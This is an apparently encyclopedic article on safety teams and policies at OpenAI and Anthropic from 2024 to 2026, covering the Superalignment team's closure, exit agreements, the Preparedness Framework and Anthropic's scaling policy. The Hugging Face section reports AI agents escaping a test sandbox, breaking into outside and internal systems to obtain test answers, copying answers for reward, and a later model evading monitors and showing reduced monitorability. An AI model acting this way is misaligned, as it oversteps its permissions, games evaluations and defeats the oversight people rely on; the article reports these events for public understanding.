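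Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model, according to Quartz. Sutskever wrote that he expected OpenAI to build AGI that would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only "I resigned". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates that post to 15 May.

On 17 May, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended by urging the remaining employees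 to change the company's culture.

News of the team's closure came out the same day. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people still on the team to other groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with the rest of its research and had begun doing so "weeks ago" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). If so, the company had decided to break up the team before its leaders resigned. Kahn reported only that OpenAI told the staff about the closure after Leike left.

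Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a longer answer. They said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and they wanted safety work to focus more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. On 21 May OpenAI (2024) added that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

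Moving safety researchers into other groups has the usual advantage of putting them beside the engineers. But Holmes granted in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would put safety first. The Superalignment team's work had no immediate use in any product. Once its members joined other groups, they had to compete for time and chips with projects that were immediately useful, and they no longer had a leader whose only job was to argue for their work. OpenAI later dispersed its smaller Mission Alignment team in much the same way, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

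### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received the promised computing power, citing six anonymous people familiar with its work. They said the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and that its share never came close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

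Teams could also ask for extra capacity between the quarterly reviews. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who helped make the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

Five of the six said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, which would suggest that Sutskever's loss of influence had damaged the team. The sixth said the trouble had existed from the start. The timing matters for judging OpenAI's motives. If the shortage began in November, the company may have meant its promise and changed its mind after a bitter fight, whereas a shortage in July would mean that OpenAI was already failing to meet its commitment when it made the announcement.

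The six people who spoke to Kahn had reasons to side with the team, and no one has published the budget figures that would show whether it was short of computing power. But they gave broadly the same account, and Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name.

Their evidence does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Only ten months of the four years had passed, so OpenAI could have been on schedule if it planned to use most of the computing power in the final year. But with such a plan, it would have had little reason to keep refusing requests that would still have left the team far below the promised level. Once the team had closed, OpenAI could keep the promise only by counting the work of other groups.

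### Exit agreements and vested equity

On the day the team's closure became public, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage from Vox that Willison (2024) quotes.

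Vested equity is the share in a company that an employee has already earned by working there. Technology firms often pay lower salaries and make up the difference in equity, and at OpenAI a departing employee's stake could be worth millions of dollars. Confidentiality agreements are common in the industry, but companies rarely threaten to take back vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called the practice "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

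Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. One letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In a leaked message to employees, quoted by Hasnain, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had reportedly signed the nondisclosure agreement. Gizmodo noted that some employees had only a week to decide.

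Altman signed a document dated 10 April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and, according to Vox, gave that company almost unlimited power over the equity. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause or knew how managers were using them. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

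OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised not to enforce the nondisparagement terms and to remove them from its standard paperwork, according to NBC Los Angeles. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The exception could have left some senior people bound, since they were the most likely to have negotiated their own terms.

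Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 is weak evidence of whether they had serious complaints. Anyone who did had a strong financial reason to stay quiet and could not explain why. Friendly farewells are only slightly more informative. Sutskever's may have been entirely sincere, but he wrote it before OpenAI withdrew the terms.

Public criticism from the same period deserves more weight because critics could lose money by speaking out. Leike posted his complaints six days before OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, so he was risking his equity if the standard terms applied to him. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their equity.

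### Letters from Congress

Legislators took up both the computing pledge and the exit agreements that summer, after current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter in June asking for a "right to warn" the public. On 22 July, five U.S. senators, including Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, sent Altman twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20% commitment and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research. They also asked whether the company could still punish critics by stopping them from selling their shares. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so former staff who kept their shares depended largely on sales organised by the company to turn them into money.

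On 1 August the Republican senator Charles Grassley followed with questions about confidentiality. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had sought such consent since 2023 and how often OpenAI had given it.

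Kwon answered the first group of senators on 31 July. He said that in March OpenAI had set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" for reporting concerns, and that its employee handbook banned retaliation. He also said the company had voided the nondisparagement terms for all current and former employees, which went further than its announcement in May. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. The second number matters because a hotline offers little protection if the managers being criticized decide what happens to the reports.

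These letters could not force OpenAI to change, but in response the company put some of its promises in writing to elected officials, who could later hold it to them.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May, eleven days after news of the team's closure, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on important safety decisions. The committee had 90 days to review the company's procedures. OpenAI (2024) named nine members: four directors, including Altman and the chairman, Bret Taylor, and five senior employees, including Schulman. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company whose safety they were supposed to oversee, and the committee could only make recommendations.

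The board corrected much of this in September. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with the committee's concerns. OpenAI (2025) confirmed this power in a document for the Paris AI summit the following February.

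The committee had more formal power than the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to do research and had not given a say over launches. But its part-time directors could only stop a release if someone showed them a problem, and they could not develop the methods for finding one. The committee was independent of OpenAI's managers but not of its board. Kolter had joined the board in August 2024, a month before he became the committee's chairman, so he shared the directors' responsibility for the company as a whole.

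### Where the staff went

Leike joined Anthropic later in May and continued his alignment research there. Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. Schulman, who had taken over the team's research in May, also left for Anthropic in August.

Other safety researchers had begun leaving before the closure. Kahn counted at least six departures, from several teams, in the months up to May. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. By late August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). That figure covers more than one team, so it does not show how many of the 25 people OpenAI reassigned in May were still there.

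## OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams, 2024 to 2026

After it closed the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke up two smaller groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment by February 2026. In July 2026 it divided up the work of a third, Preparedness, though it denies having disbanded the team. Preparedness assessed whether new models could contribute to a catastrophe, and was the closest of the three to launch decisions.

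### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which, according to Fortune (2024), thought about policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. He had worked at the company for more than six years, first as a research scientist and later as head of policy research. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving that Friday and that OpenAI would distribute his team among other groups.

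He also published an essay on whether OpenAI was ready for the technology it was trying to build. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". He used readiness to mean roughly the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for people's benefit.

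Brundage distinguished whether anyone was ready in 2024 from whether they were on course to be ready in time, although he thought the gaps were big enough to occupy him for the rest of his career. His remark also reported the opinions of OpenAI's leaders. If he was right about those opinions, the leaders knew they had a great deal left to do, but we can't infer how much they were willing to delay in order to do it.

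Brundage said one reason he left was OpenAI's limits on publishing. He thought it reasonable for a company to have such limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his independent work.

Obsolete suggests that his friendly tone may have been partly tactical, because someone who believes a company can still change will not want to scare off safety-minded recruits. This is a guess, but it fits his farewell message, in which he told colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission and that they had an obligation to speak up.

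The team's economists moved to a group under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The others went to various teams, and Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. He did not say in his message how large AGI Readiness was or why OpenAI was breaking it up instead of appointing a new leader.

### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam led it, and it had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026. Platformer, which broke the news, described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), a TechCrunch report, quoted a more technical description from the company, which included keeping its systems "consistently aligned with human values". That sounds closer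 to the work of the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people when it closed.

OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had given the members other roles. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", but The Next Web reported that by August he too had left. Any AGI Readiness projects that his team had taken over and continued therefore changed hands twice in less than a year and a half.

### Preparedness and its leaders

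OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in late 2023. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at the company "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a team working on healthcare. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change.

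When Obsolete asked about Candela's move in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that preparedness work was now spread across several teams and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over governance. Sixteen months later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team.

The company then changed course and advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). He announced on 3 February 2026 that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to prepare (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro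 to lead AI safety*).

Five months later OpenAI reorganised the staff around him. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, whose work included the preparedness tests, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, now vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan, citing a *Wired* report of 10 July, noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

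### What the Preparedness Framework requires

The team's work fed into a published set of rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from December 2023, deals only with "severe harm", meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability qualify, and each has two thresholds:

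| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
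| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High rating means that OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical rating also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model, because a model this capable could do harm during training or testing. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

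The framework did not define a Critical standard. It listed sample safeguards for High models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or isolating it from the internet. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the response to Critical abilities was still missing. The halt clause therefore committed OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI would decide later what would allow it to start again.

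Under the first version, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower, and could release it only if the risk was "medium" or lower. It also covered persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025 and now handles through its other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, broadly welcomed the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields.

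Under the framework, staff test a model and write a report on what it can do. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision. He can do so without waiting for the group, which in the framework's words has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

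OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, establish that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

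The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had also given them no direct internet access. The models got out of the test environment anyway, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

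OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI has deactivated the prototype.

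Two months earlier, in May, an internal OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. In one case an agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and still got credit. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

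These dates make it harder to blame the break-in on OpenAI's reorganisations. Scandinaro was running Preparedness when colleagues saw the warning signs, and Heidecke was still head of safety systems. Having a named team for catastrophic risk evidently did not ensure that someone would act on those signs. In its statement of 21 July and later updates, OpenAI mentioned the Safety Advisory Group, the board's committee and an outside assessment by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but not the Preparedness team.

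Nor was the problem confined to OpenAI. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### The August slowdown

The break-in made some outsiders wonder whether OpenAI had already built a Critical model and should have stopped. Fortune (2026) put the question to AI safety experts on 25 July. The agents had found a flaw unknown to the software's maker and had attacked another company without human direction. That resembles the framework's definition of Critical, but one successful break-in does not show that a model could do the same to "many" well-defended critical systems. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and never designated the prototype Critical.

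Astra, which OpenAI said had taken no part in the break-in, was the first model to receive one. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

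OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%. If staff received a top-priority alert and could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. This reversed the default followed in June, when the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

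OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed Astra's Critical rating after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also judged there that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the launch restrictions.

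OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

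OpenAI conducted these tests itself, and one result went against the others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had fallen, meaning that people and automated monitors could learn less from its written reasoning. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to release Astra.

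It is hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt clause. It paused a good deal of work, at considerable cost, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. The clause permits development to resume once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the company could argue that it had done so by then. But OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework first, and it had not done so. On 18 August it was still promising a revision. In late September, after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for its new training practices. Outsiders therefore learned what OpenAI required of a Critical model when it was already applying those requirements to one.

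### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. On 18 August, the day OpenAI described its training pause, a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

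Both sides agree that OpenAI split the work by subject, and the three areas match the framework's three categories. Nobody appears to have been dismissed. Scandinaro stayed at the company in a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that can improve itself. The Next Web reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". The offering could value OpenAI at $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

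OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether what remains is a team. OpenAI can reasonably call it one if the specialists still work together under Jain, but the *Financial Times* has a reasonable case if nobody now has Scandinaro's old job of assessing all three kinds of risk together. It would help to know whether anyone has replaced him and how many people still do this work full time, which OpenAI did not say in the statement that The Next Web printed.

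Formal authority changed less than some coverage suggested. The Next Web wrote of the decision that a model had become critical that, under the old structure, "a named team owned that call". Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes that judgement and the chief executive makes the final decision. The framework assigns no task to a Preparedness team by name. The split matters more for the evidence that reaches the group, which now comes from specialists in several existing teams. They report to Jain, who under the July plan reported to the vice-president responsible for both research and safety.

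That summer, OpenAI's models attacked another company, OpenAI removed the team that dealt with such dangers, and a still more dangerous model followed, but this order does not prove that any of these events caused the next. OpenAI had begun merging safety into research before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and it had spread preparedness work across several teams as early as 2025. The slowdown of Astra is also not clear evidence that the new arrangement works. OpenAI first paused work on its frontier models immediately after the break-in, when Preparedness may still have been intact, and by mid-August it had not said who decided to slow Astra.

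## Anthropic, a company founded by departing safety staff

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. "Safety staff" only partly describes the founders, because although they worried about the dangers of advanced AI, some had also helped to build OpenAI's most capable models. The founders ran Anthropic themselves, so they did not have to ask executives for computing power, as Leike's team at OpenAI later did.

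### The case for building frontier models

The founders argued that people worried about AI should build frontier models themselves, partly for research. In a note to the 2023 announcement of its safety policy, Anthropic called work with such models "an essential ingredient" in developing new ways to reduce the risk. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable systems, which outsiders cannot inspect or retrain.

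The founders also hoped to set norms. If a company with popular products adopts a safeguard, its rivals find it harder to call it impractical, and lawmakers have a working example to copy. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". When it explained a revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that 11 other companies had such frameworks by then, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

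Critics object that Anthropic sped up the AI race by joining it. Each new Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next one sooner, and Anthropic has to keep selling better models to fund the next ones. Its safety research may then only offset a danger that the company helped bring closer.

The founders reply that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, so staying out would leave the work to people who care less about the risks. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company predicted that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic to find out who is right. A weakness of the reply is that any competitor could make it at any time, however dangerous its models had become. A company that relies on it needs some way to show that it would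 stop, and Anthropic offered one in 2023.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and was the first safety framework of its kind. It dealt with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. It placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

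Each level required protection against theft before the company trained a model at that level, and against misuse before anyone used it. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" those security measures.

Staff were to test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for improvements in method.) Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model's abilities were still slightly below the level that worried it. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, staff had to pause training and investigate:

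- If the test had been too cautious, they would design a better one and update the policy before continuing.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, they would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

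Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly, but only after consulting governments.

Ordinary competition was not an emergency of this kind. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that the danger from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a danger too. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the rules the company was adopting unilaterally.

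The board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up in 2023. The policy therefore never bound the company as a law or contract would have.

### Exceptions added before 2026

Anthropic loosened several parts of the policy before it gave up the promise itself. In 2024, for instance, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter deadline led to rushed work.

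The second version, in October 2024, made a more important change by widening the emergency exception to cover competitors. Anthropic explained in a footnote to the May 2025 edition that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of that in the 2023 footnote. OpenAI included a similar exception in its own framework in 2025.

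In May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if it could not provide the ASL-3 security a model needed. The pause would cover any model of equal or greater ability and last until the company could provide that security. Executives could approve a quicker substitute, provided it gave the same level of assurance.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month because it could no longer make a strong argument that its models posed little risk of helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It credits the policy with pushing staff to develop more accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is the best evidence that the policy affected daily work, although it comes from the company itself.

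Earlier that month, Anthropic had also made the security requirement easier to meet by no longer requiring ASL-3 to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do so and that the greater danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. By the company's account, it met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, so it never had to choose between keeping its promise to pause and keeping up with competitors.

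### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections in the first category. The second contains the most demanding measures, such as making it hard for state-backed hackers to steal a model. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

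Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety, and Anthropic must then make a case at least as good. "Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

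Neither promise covers the case that critics of the race worry about most, in which rivals are close behind and less careful. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). But it always had that freedom. The 2023 policy was valuable because Anthropic had said in advance when it would pause.

In return, the company agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. It must also maintain a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as "not hard commitments". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. If the two justify going ahead largely by the risk from other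 developers, the board and the Trust must also approve.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- Thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could not show that the risk was low, but such tests could not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
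- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The company said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but that this would have undermined their purpose. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before having to keep it, because it expected competition to make doing so too difficult.

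Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gave another reason, which Williams and Freund summarise as a perverse incentive. If declaring that a model had reached a high threshold meant enormous expense or a pause, staff would be under pressure to conclude that it had not.

### How firm the old promise was

Accounts of the revision differ on what Anthropic gave up. Semafor reported that under the old policy the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, but the policy required particular safeguards, not certainty. Karnofsky describes the old commitments to pause as "implied", and Williams and Freund note that the exception for competitors made all of them conditional in principle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic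 had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

The 2023 text mostly supports Mowshowitz, since Anthropic used the words "we commit to pause" and made no exception for ordinary rivals. Karnofsky's word also has some basis, because Anthropic wrote when announcing the policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. By 2025, anyone who read the footnotes could have known the promise was conditional. But Anthropic had publicised the promise much more than the exception, and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting people who thought the commitment was binding.

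Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also thought the Risk Reports made Anthropic more open. They worried mainly that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

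### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the new policy took effect. In two years at the company, he had studied why AI models flatter their users, helped deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

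In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma told his colleagues that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He praised his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. He said he had achieved what he wanted to at the company and now hoped to write and perhaps to study poetry.

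Sharma did not accuse Anthropic of releasing an unsafe model, breaking its policy or punishing anyone who objected. He did not mention the coming revision either, so its timing is weak evidence that it caused him to leave. He did not say what the pressures were or who applied them. In a footnote, he said he had written about them in more detail in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and the other on transparency and accountability inside the company. He said he would like to share the documents but that confidentiality agreements prevented him.

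Since at least May 2025, Anthropic has promised in its policy not to use nondisparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Under this promise, Sharma was free to criticise Anthropic, whereas departing OpenAI staff could not safely criticise OpenAI before May 2024. But he could not show anyone the documents they would have needed to judge his criticism.

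Sharma's letter received about 1 million views in two days, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for Leike's posts about OpenAI and more than 100 million for a warning by Jacob Coxon that September. Leike had made specific complaints, and Kahn's sources later supported the one about computing power. Sharma's letter credibly describes how the work felt to him, but it contains no claim that a journalist or regulator could check.

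### Who controls Anthropic

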